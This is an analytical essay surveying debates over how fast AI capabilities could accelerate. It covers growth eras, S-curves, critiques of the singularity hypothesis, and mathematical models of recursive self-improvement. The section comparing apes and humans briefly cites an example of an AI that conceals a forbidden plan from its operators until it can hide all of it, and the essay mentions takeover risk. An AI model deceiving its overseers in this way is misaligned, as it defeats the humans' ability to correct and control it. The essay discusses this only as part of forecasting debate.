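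The test sounds as if it guarantees four years of obvious warning, but it doesn't. In *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the figures are:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
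| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. This takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though growth looks normal in year 1 and the economy doubles in year 5. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the economy would grow by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast.

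The test also measures the economy, not AI. Binder's simulation of an industrial explosion starts with AI that can already do human cognitive work, yet electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time. A sudden advance in software followed by years of building factories could therefore be classified as a slow takeoff.

### Growth eras and S-curves

Christiano's argument assumes that large changes have precursors, and economic history partly supports him. Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) fitted two million years of world output with three eras, each growing at its own steady rate. In round figures he used later, output doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years under industry.

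In each era, output grew a few hundredfold, or roughly eight doublings, at about a hundred times the previous era's rate. Eight doublings of 15 years take 120 years, so the industrial era could end within the next century. Another hundredfold increase in the growth rate would reduce the doubling time to about 55 days. Hanson says the data suggest this only "weakly", which is fair because they include just two transitions.

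Hanson's eras need no superhuman inventor, because the whole economy changes its way of growing. But the change is not entirely smooth, since the growth rate is steady within an era and then rises steeply over a period that is short compared with the previous era. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same history could reflect either continuous acceleration or the arrival of a new kind of growth. Hanson found that the Industrial Revolution was the smoother transition because industry worked alongside farming, whereas farming had replaced hunting. If AI mostly works alongside people at first, an intermediate period of fast growth is more likely than if it replaces them almost at once.

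Kurzweil finds acceleration within the industrial era as well. According to his "law of accelerating returns" (Kurzweil 2001), every method of doing something follows an S-curve. But by the time a method nears its limits, people have used it to develop a successor, which starts its own S-curve. The successive curves add up to continuing growth.

Kurzweil's main example is computing. As engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He argues that better computers help engineers design the next ones, which by itself produces exponential growth, and that people also spend more and more on computing, which raises the percentage growth rate.

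For the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year y, he fitted the curve

10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11).

On this curve the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and just over four months in 2100. Growth is faster than exponential but does not become infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil still speaks of a singularity, because progress would look almost vertical to people today, but he adds that "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large".

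In Kurzweil's account, the human level has no special place on the curve of accelerating progress. He expects machines to go well beyond it soon after they reach it, because they can copy skills to each other and think faster than people, but he sees this as a continuation of the same acceleration.

The pattern in computing is real, but the extrapolation has proved too optimistic. The curve implied that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain. Nvidia's leading consumer graphics card at that time cost about $1,600 and performed roughly 80 thousand billion standard-precision calculations per second, several hundred times fewer per dollar than the curve implied. The less precise arithmetic that AI uses narrows the gap but doesn't close it. There may also be no new method ready when the old one slows down. The physicist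 Theodore Modis objects that the combined curve will turn out to be an S-curve too.

### From apes to humans

Human evolution is the hardest case for Christiano's argument. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts. If slightly worse brains have nearly as much effect, chimpanzees should have a modest technological civilisation. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky asked why there were no chimpanzee spaceships that got a tenth of the way to the Moon. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* explains that people infer from this that AI might at some point become much more capable very quickly, since humans did so within a few million years of separating from chimpanzees, which was very quick by the standards of earlier evolution.

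Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing in forests, not for anything like science or engineering. An ability that is not being selected for can change abruptly as a side effect, whereas AI developers try to make their systems as useful as possible at every stage. He therefore expects an AI at the chimpanzee stage to be far more useful than a chimpanzee, which leaves a much smaller jump to the human stage.

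*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* adds that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, because genes don't record it. Humans began passing knowledge on through language and culture, so each generation could build on what the last had learned. Developers already train AI on that accumulated knowledge, so AI has already made most of this leap.

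Yudkowsky answers that evolution produced a fairly small change that opened up many fields at once, without aiming to. Such changes therefore exist, and AI developers might come across one too. Circumstances can also make a small difference matter a great deal. In Yudkowsky's reactor example, the reaction keeps growing once k rises even slightly above 1. Similarly, an AI that could hide only 95 per cent of a forbidden plan from its operators would have good reason to wait, but it might act once it could hide the whole plan.

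Christiano's reply greatly weakens the comparison with apes, because it explains the sudden leap without assuming that intelligence itself has a threshold. But AI could still have a threshold of its own, because developers can aim only for kinds of usefulness they know how to measure, and an ability they don't measure could appear as a side effect.

The record of AI so far partly supports both sides. People have paid to use each generation of language models, as Christiano's account of investors would suggest. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic recently produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Earlier models had improved at mathematics for years without any such effect on research. Steady improvement can evidently have a sudden effect once a system is good enough to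 solve problems that people can't.

That burst of results helped change Christiano's own expectations. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he also saw very little chance of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth".

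This is awkward for the 2018 argument because Christiano expected weaker AI to transform the world before superintelligence arrived, and world output is still growing at roughly its usual rate. If superintelligence came in 2027 and doubled output within its first year, the takeoff would fail his test. It could pass if factories and power stations took several years to catch up, but then the test would measure the pace of construction more than the pace of AI.

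### Gradual does not mean slow

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "slow". AI Impacts cites definitions by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The takeoff in the table above is slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's.

Progress could also become drastic without any further change in the shape of the curve. If it became ten times as fast as today and then stayed at that pace, world output would double every two and a half years instead of every 25. This would still be ordinary exponential growth, at about 32 per cent a year. Output would never double within a single year, so this world could never fail Christiano's test.

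In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call this kind of change "a century in a decade". At ten times the historical speed, the period from the discovery of nuclear fission to the bombing of Hiroshima would have lasted eight months, and the period from the first satellite to the first Moon landing would have lasted 14. Elections, court cases and international negotiations would not automatically speed up, so a government elected for four years would face forty years' worth of technical change.

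The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in a 2026 note that even automating every well-defined task in most intellectual jobs would cause no sudden break, because people would still do the essential but hard-to-specify work between the tasks. He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that their users are much better off.

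This is good evidence that automating tasks is different from speeding up results. But progress can still be fast when a human bottleneck limits it. If people still do a tenth of a team's work, for example, the team can speed up at most tenfold. That limit would rule out a runaway explosion but still allow a century of progress in a decade.

### The level AI reaches

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, argues that if gradual progress can be this disruptive, whether an explosion happens may not matter so much. Smith, an economics writer and an admirer of Vinge's fiction, complains that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow down to prevent an explosion. He thinks this may be the wrong focus, and that how capable AI becomes without an explosion may matter more.

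Many dangers depend on what AI can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. An AI that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus would be a threat whether it was developed in a month or over ten years. The same is true of an AI that could do most jobs more cheaply than people. Being confident that no explosion is coming is therefore not enough to conclude that AI is safe.

The forecasters' numbers partly support Smith. Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, debated the researcher Ege Erdil in November 2026, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) summarises their views. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50 per cent. Erdil put it at about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation was 2040. They agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge and that the world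 needed a plan in either case.

But speed determines how much time people have to respond. A government could stockpile vaccines, pass laws and learn from small accidents over ten years, but could do very little of this in a few months, even if AI ended up at the same level. The two views also lead to different rules. If the level matters most, regulators should limit AI's capabilities, however slowly it reaches them. Narayanan would rather regulate the process by which AI improves itself without people, which he considers a more important and more practical target than any threshold for superintelligence or harm.

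## The case that progress slows or levels off

Christiano, Hanson and Kurzweil disagree about the shape of future growth, but all three expect it to speed up. Other writers expect AI progress to slow or level off, though many of them accept that machines could one day match people.

### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes the most careful version of this case. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he takes the hypothesis to be that self-improving AI will gain general intelligence at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and humanity's future depends on them. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level, and disputes only the claim about growth.

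An intelligence explosion requires very fast growth. Intelligence that rose by 2 per cent a year would need almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would need twenty. In a model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the same increase takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. The growth also has to last, and fast growth often doesn't. According to a famous extrapolation from 1960, the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and its growth is slowing.

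Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. One is that a claim this far outside experience starts with a low probability, so its defenders need strong evidence, not just a proof that an explosion is possible. Another is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first, and points to falling research productivity in medicine, farming and chipmaking. Employing AI researchers would not solve this, because the problem itself is difficult, whoever works on it.

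His next reason is bottlenecks. An algorithm can run no faster than its slowest part, and better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, some of which will be hard to speed up. Hardware also has physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and pushing more energy through a circuit can overheat it. Finally, performance has risen much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

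These are good reasons to doubt the hypothesis as Thorstad defines it, but they might not apply to a smaller explosion. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". The scenario that worries Chan and colleagues, with progress more than ten times as fast as today, takes nine doublings of software efficiency and doesn't require a machine that surpasses people as far as people surpass mice.

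### His answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. If Chalmers spoke only of design ability instead, the example would have to show one good designer producing another, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

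Bostrom's argument has more parts. He writes

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance,

where optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. Suppose a constant human effort doubles a system's ability every 18 months. Each unit of effort then brings a larger gain than the one before, so recalcitrance must be falling in proportion to 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence. Once the system does the work itself, optimisation power rises with I as well. Growth is then proportional to I × I, which leads to a mathematical singularity.

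Bostrom based the 18 months on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and on advances in software. Thorstad answers that chipmakers kept Moore's law going only by greatly increasing their research effort, and that doubling the transistors doesn't double the intelligence. The historical record therefore suggests that recalcitrance rises. If it rose in proportion to intelligence, it would cancel the growth in optimisation power, and intelligence would increase by the same amount every year.

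Bostrom also suggested that an AI might improve quickly by absorbing something like the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad saw no reason to expect superintelligence from this, because humanity already has that knowledge. Developers have since tried something similar by training language models on much of the Internet. As Thorstad expected, the models didn't immediately become superintelligent, but they gained a much wider range of abilities than one would expect from access to a large library.

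Thorstad shows that two well-known arguments fall short, but not that their conclusion is false. His criticism applies less well to newer work such as that of Chan and colleagues, who try to measure the returns to software research instead of inferring them from Turing or Moore's law. But their estimated ranges are wide enough that he could reasonably say nobody has yet met the burden of proof.

### Modis, Kurzweil and the S-curve

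Modis, the physicist who criticised Kurzweil's extrapolation, goes further than Thorstad. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that every natural growth process that looks exponential turns out to be the start of an S-curve. His model is the logistic equation,

rate of growth = a × X × (1 − X/M),

where X is the quantity that grows, M its ceiling and a a constant. When rabbits enter a fenced field, they multiply slowly at first because there are few of them, and slowly at the end because the field can support few more. Early on, the curve is very hard to tell from an exponential. Even at 13 per cent of the ceiling, the exponential is only 15 per cent too high. Modis estimates that by the time a trend seriously affects society it has usually reached 7 to 13 per cent of its ceiling, so that at most a fourteenfold increase remains.

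Modis's own examples have not all held up. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold after 2012. Intel's Poulson processor, the latest in his data, had about three billion. By Thorstad's figure, the best circuits of 2022 had 114 billion, about 37 times as many, although manufacturers reach such numbers partly by joining chips together. Modis also fitted an S-curve to total US oil production. Fracking then raised yearly output above its 1970 peak, an increase no one could have predicted from a curve fitted to the older methods.

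Kurzweil would call fracking a new S-curve. In *One Half an Argument*, he says that adding more data to his charts reveals a "cascade" of such curves. Modis thinks the cascade itself forms an S-curve, and expects its steps to grow larger and longer until the middle, then smaller and shorter. In his example, a dock worker notices that the product names on a manufacturer's boxes change three times as often as they used to, and could conclude that the technology is about 87 per cent exhausted.

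If new AI models arrived at ever shorter intervals, that would be a sign of approaching runaway growth on Vinge's account, but Modis could take it as a sign that the technology was nearing the end of its development. The size of the improvements would distinguish the two cases, because improvements should shrink along with the intervals if Modis is right.

Modis and Kurzweil also disagree about data that Modis collected. He grouped the turning points in the history of the universe into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet, and Kurzweil used them in *The Singularity Is Near* as evidence of acceleration. Modis assumes that all the milestones are equally important, and defines importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. When milestones come closer together, each therefore brings more change. If that change grows exponentially, the next milestone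 was due in 2009 and four more by 2021. If it rises and then falls, like the slope of an S-curve, the next is due in 2033 and the one after that in 2078.

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) found that none of the five had appeared and concluded that change would soon begin to decline. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet. It came 14 years later than the exponential forecast and ten years earlier than his own. His new curve puts the next milestone around 2050.

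The missing milestones are fair evidence against a steep exponential but much weaker evidence about what AI will do next, because Modis's method gives every milestone the same importance. If AI turned out to matter far more than the Internet, his calculation could not show it.

### One curve for all of history

Modis and Kurzweil disagree about which curve fits history, but perhaps no single curve does. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) makes this criticism of both. An S-curve suits a quantity with a built-in maximum, such as the percentage of people who own a telephone. The history of technology has no such maximum and depends on particular events, so fitting one curve to it as if it were a single natural process "assumes what it tries to explain".

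Modis has had trouble predicting ceilings even for quantities that have a maximum. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the growth of the Internet and concluded that use in the United States had reached its ceiling, at 72 per cent of the population. Fisher and Severini put use at about 92 per cent today. Modis allowed that a new S-curve might begin after a decade or so of slow growth. But if a forecaster can add a curve whenever growth resumes, his position is hard to distinguish from Kurzweil's.

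Exponential forecasts have no better record over long periods. Fisher and Severini give the example of the historian Henry Adams, who used the growth of coal mining to forecast in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

Even the claim that progress has accelerated so far depends on what one counts. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008), a philosopher born in 1956, thought his own lifetime had brought less change than that of a grandmother who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. This is a personal selection, and someone else could choose inventions that suggest the opposite. But it does show that computers can get faster without people's lives changing faster.

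Nordmann also mocked enthusiasts' forecast that brain-computer interfaces would match the speed of speech by 2020. The enthusiasts were extrapolating from an increase from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006. In 2023, the Stanford team's decoder was still less than half as fast as conversation. The forecast was too optimistic, but the technology came much closer to it than Nordmann's tone suggested.

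Fisher and Severini prefer to ask whether innovations appear faster than bottlenecks. If bottlenecks multiply faster, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress stays steady. If innovations appear faster, each makes the next one easier and the result is a singularity. They doubt that evidence can settle which of these cases describes our world. Their doubt seems right for the whole of history, but too pessimistic for the next few years of AI research, where developers can measure how much progress a given effort brings.

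### AI as normal technology

Narayanan's doubt that automating tasks would cause a sudden break is part of a broader view he developed with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) group AI with electricity and the Internet, which transformed society but still count as normal in their sense. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They present their view as a description of current AI, a prediction for the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

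The prediction depends on separating steps that would be combined in a single curve of progress. In slides with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods and capabilities, such as language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as an AI code editor. Diffusion begins with early users, who might make simple apps with AI, and continues as people adapt to what the products can do. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

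A developer can release a better model within months, but a hospital needs longer to start using it because it has to retrain staff, change its procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. Factories likewise took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and only later redesigned their buildings around many small ones.

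Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this view as AI has improved. Their September 2025 companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, compares their view with *AI 2027*, and they plan to publish a book on it in 2027. In *AI As Normal Technology*, a January 2026 conversation from Future Knowledge, Kapoor again presented AI as a powerful but ordinary technology shaped by human institutions and incentives. Narayanan still takes the feedback loop seriously, and in a 2026 note he proposed regulating AI that improves itself without people.

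The argument is strongest for the economy as a whole and weaker inside an AI company, whose researchers can use their own models without waiting for others to adopt them.

### Vinge's futures without a singularity

Vinge described a future of this kind several times. His 1993 essay considered what would happen if the brain were far more powerful than most people thought, or if machines could not have minds. In either case, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. People would have very powerful computers that never "woke up". The period would probably look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted. Vinge noted that Stent himself had said the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence would overturn this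 prediction.

In the April 2005 talk, Vinge called this scenario "Legacy Software Forever" and proposed a half-joking "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law". It holds that the greatest possible effectiveness of software, E, rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, H:

E = k × log H,

where k is a constant. Each tenfold improvement in hardware then adds the same fixed amount to what software can do. If hardware improves exponentially, software improves in a straight line. Unlike an S-curve, however, this relationship has no ceiling. Software can eventually pass any level, including the human one, as long as the hardware keeps improving.

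Vinge's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) gives the fullest version of this case. In its "Age of Failed Dreams" scenario, people never work out how to write the necessary software, and large automation projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide the failure. Customers then have no use for better chips, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's law ends before chips reach their physical limits. The Singularity still has not happened by 2040.

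Vinge also considered what might come next, such as a long golden age with a smaller, longer-lived population, or a repeated cycle of disaster and recovery, which he feared was much more plausible. He still hadn't given up his own prediction.

Thorstad expects limits on chips to hold back AI, whereas Vinge imagined that failure in software would hold back chips. Vinge's scenario has not come about so far. Developers avoided much of the problem he feared by training systems on data instead of designing every ability by hand, and demand for AI chips has grown rapidly.

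### What the results of 2025 and 2026 change

Recent results have also weakened an objection that the AI researcher Toby Walsh considered among the strongest. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but no runaway growth, because being good at a task is different from being able to improve how one learns it. At the time, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but people had made all the improvements. AI now writes code and runs experiments to help develop its successors. Walsh's distinction still matters, because AI can help with research without making it accelerate.

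The mathematical results of 2026 partly weaken the argument that progress will slow as ideas get harder to find. Thorstad is right that AI researchers can't replenish the supply of easy ideas, but they may be able to find harder ones that people couldn't. OpenAI's agents solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, though they relied on a strategy that people had developed. Their success shows that machines can make discoveries that were too hard for people, but not that the next discoveries will come as quickly.

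The arguments from physical limits and slow adoption look much stronger. Computing power per dollar has fallen far behind Kurzweil's projected curve, and the widespread use of AI for coding has not yet made software releases or economic growth much faster. This evidence doesn't rule out an explosion in software alone, but it counts against the idea that the rest of the world would immediately keep up.

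Rapid progress in AI can't refute Modis, because an S-curve also rises rapidly at first. But evidence could show that his rule of a fourteenfold remaining increase is wrong. Chan and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of AI training doubles every 4.5 months. If efficiency were already at 7 per cent of its ceiling, it would be about half of what the exponential predicts by the spring of 2028. If efficiency still matched the exponential then, the ceiling would have to be much higher than Modis's rule allows.

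## What growth curves a feedback loop can produce

What separates an S-curve from an intelligence explosion is how the speed of progress depends on the progress already made. Most models of the feedback loop express this with one short equation,

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is the ability of AI, t is time, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how much faster progress becomes as AI improves. If r is 0, doubling A makes no difference to the speed of progress. If r is 1, it doubles the speed, and if r is 2, it makes progress four times as fast.

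### What the exponent does

The table follows five values of r, starting from A = 1, with k = 1 and time in years.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | A after nine years | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 10 | Straight line |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 30 | Between a straight line and an exponential |
| 1 | The same | 8,100 | Exponential |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 10 billion | Super-exponential, with a mathematical singularity after 10 years |
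| 2 | 0.5 times | – | Super-exponential, with a mathematical singularity after 1 year |

Any exponent above 1 leads to a mathematical singularity, however small the excess. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) showed that with an exponent of 1 + 1/n, A becomes infinite at time n. Lowering the exponent to 1.01 therefore postpones the mathematical singularity to year 100 but doesn't remove it.

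When r is below 1, the percentage growth rate keeps falling, but A never stops rising. The equation can't produce Modis's S-curve without an extra term for the ceiling.

Economists call r an elasticity, which here means the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when A rises by 1 per cent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses r to define "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without growth in the number of researchers or the amount of compute. The paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. In the equation above, every r greater than 1 produces both, so the two are easy to confuse.

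### Where r comes from

The usual derivation starts from a model of how researchers produce ideas, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and the constant δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work, since twice as many people working at once usually achieve less than twice as much. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

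If the number of human researchers stays fixed, r is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so growth slows. In Jones's account, technology keeps growing exponentially only because it supports a growing population, which supplies more researchers.

AI changes the equation because better technology then supplies the researchers directly. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the compute available for research. If AI does all the work, the research workforce is L = C × A, and putting this into Jones's equation gives

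dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

So r = 1 + λ − β. Automation has added λ to the exponent, and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. Doubling software efficiency doubles the workforce, which raises research output by a factor of 1.74 after allowing for duplicated work. The problems become 1.41 times as hard. The percentage growth rate therefore rises by 23 per cent, and r is 1.3. If β were 1, the problems would become twice as hard, the growth rate would fall by 13 per cent, and r would be 0.8. Many studies report the ratio λ/β instead of r. The two numbers can differ, but λ/β is above 1 exactly when r is.

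Compute (C) appears only in the constant part of the equation, so giving a company ten times as many chips makes everything happen sooner but doesn't turn a process that slows down into one that accelerates. That would change if better AI brought in money for more chips, because C would then rise with A.

The step from Jones's equation to r assumes that enough copies of a mediocre AI can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates only if AI's efficiency and the share of research tasks it can do both grow fast enough, since even very efficient AI is of limited use if people still have to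 do the hardest tasks.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In Tadepalli's model, sustained acceleration still always ends in a mathematical singularity. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. The speed of research need not depend on a power of A, so he replaces kA^r with an unspecified function f(A) and asks which functions make A reach infinity in a finite time.

The time needed to gain a small amount of ability is that amount divided by the current speed, f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the total time,

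∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

If A grows at the rate f(A), the growth curve has a mathematical singularity when A reaches infinity in a finite time. Starting from A = 1, that time is exactly 1 unit for f(A) = A². For f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth, the time is infinite.

Between these two lies

dA/dt = A log A.

Here the percentage growth rate is proportional to log A, so it rises by the same amount every time A doubles. Growth is super-exponential, and the doubling times shrink roughly in the pattern 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The sum of that series has no limit, whereas the sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on in Yudkowsky's example never exceeds four. A therefore never becomes infinite in a finite time. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, it reaches about 7 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four.

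A process might follow this equation if each AI researcher benefits slightly from having more colleagues. The number of researchers would contribute the factor A, and the help they get from each other would contribute the factor log A. In a discussion with Vinge and Moravec that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil similarly argued that when the number of Internet users doubles, the network serves twice as many people but becomes only a little more valuable to each.

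Moravec had already come close to the exact boundary in Ord's condition. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he assumed that computers produced all new knowledge, at a rate that depended on how much computing power existing knowledge made possible. If computing power rose in proportion to knowledge, growth was exponential. If it rose with the square of knowledge, there was a mathematical singularity. He was surprised that the dividing line lay between two such tame assumptions. In 2003 he narrowed it down. If computing power rose in proportion to knowledge times its logarithm, growth was double exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grew exponentially. Squaring the logarithm produced a singularity again. He could get still closer to the line by also multiplying by the logarithm of the logarithm, then by the logarithm of that, and so on.

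The gap between exponential growth and a mathematical singularity is very narrow in these equations. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to log A. If ideas get even slightly harder to find, the growth rate eventually falls, and if returns are slightly better, A becomes infinite in finite time. Ord says this kind of growth would be little more than a footnote if AI really improved continuously.

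### Progress in generations

In the equations so far, every tiny gain helps with research immediately. In reality, researchers have to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before the gain can help. Ord compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. People hear a continuous howl because the steps are so short, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

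Steps make a large difference to the mathematics. With dA/dt = A² and A = 1 at the start, continuous growth takes A to 10 at t = 0.9, to 100 at t = 0.99 and to infinity at t = 1. Suppose instead that each generation takes one unit of time and adds A² all at once. The values are then

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, …

At t = 1, when the continuous version becomes infinite, the stepwise version has only reached 2. It still grows extremely fast, and by the tenth generation A has more than 200 digits. But every value is finite, and only a finite number of generations can occur before any given date. As long as each generation takes the same time, no amount of improvement per generation can produce a mathematical singularity.

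The only way round this is to fit infinitely many generations into a finite time. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times, meaning how long each trip around the feedback loop takes. Ord proves that there is a mathematical singularity if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite sum.
- A eventually passes every finite level as the generations continue.

He names the requirement of a finite sum after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose runner must cover infinitely many ever-shorter distances. Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ years and so on meet it, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, but times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on do not. Vinge's prediction that new minds would arrive "on a still-shorter time scale" fits both series, so it doesn't imply that anything becomes infinite.

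Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Suppose two hypothetical AI projects both start at A = 1 and take a year over their first generation. In the first project, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, it takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is slightly less, and adds 1/n to A. After a little more than two years, A is a number with 620 digits in the first project and about 3 in the second. Yet only the second project reaches a mathematical singularity, after about a hundred years.

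Of these two processes, people would have much more reason to worry about the one without a mathematical singularity. Ord's theorem is therefore a poor measure of how disruptive a real process would be, though it works well as a test of whether a model can reach infinity.

Generation time is also different from doubling time. Suppose each generation in the series 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 takes six months. The doubling time starts at six months and falls to about five weeks by the step from 42 to 1,806, even though each generation still takes six months. Chan and colleagues calculated that each doubling of software efficiency might take 76 per cent as long as the last. That would be super-exponential growth, with an r of about 1.4 in the simple equation. But whether it could continue towards a mathematical singularity would also depend on whether the time between generations was shrinking.

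### How short can a generation get?

The feedback loops in Ord's examples take from seconds to decades to complete. An AI can rewrite the software around a model, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. Designing a better way to train models takes months. Designing a successor to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print today's best chips could take decades.

The shortest loops are unlikely to drive an explosion alone because they change so little of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its own tools would probably make some useful gains and then stop improving, since the model using the tools would not have changed. It would need improvements from the slower loops to make further gains.

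Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds that these delays also limit what extra researchers can achieve. In this model, an improvement in AI raises research productivity only after a delay. Suppose each gain leads to a further gain 1.5 times as large, and the full cycle takes three months. The effect of an early improvement can multiply by at most 1.5 every three months, or about fivefold a year, no matter how many AI researchers the company runs. The company can exceed that rate only by shortening the cycle or getting a larger gain from each one.

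Some software improvements bring their full benefit only when developers train a new model from scratch, which takes three months. The main dispute about software is whether this wait would stop progress from accelerating. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that it probably wouldn't, because developers can use some of their gains to shorten training. If training becomes twice as efficient, they can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time.

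Forethought starts from a very rough estimate that software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, developers must also halve the training time, which uses up one more doubling. The pace then doubles after every six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In the growth equation, r falls from 1.2 to about 1.17. Retraining reduces r more when the feedback is stronger. For example, if the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, r falls from 2 to 1.5. But r always stays above 1 on this reasoning, so retraining weakens the acceleration without ending it.

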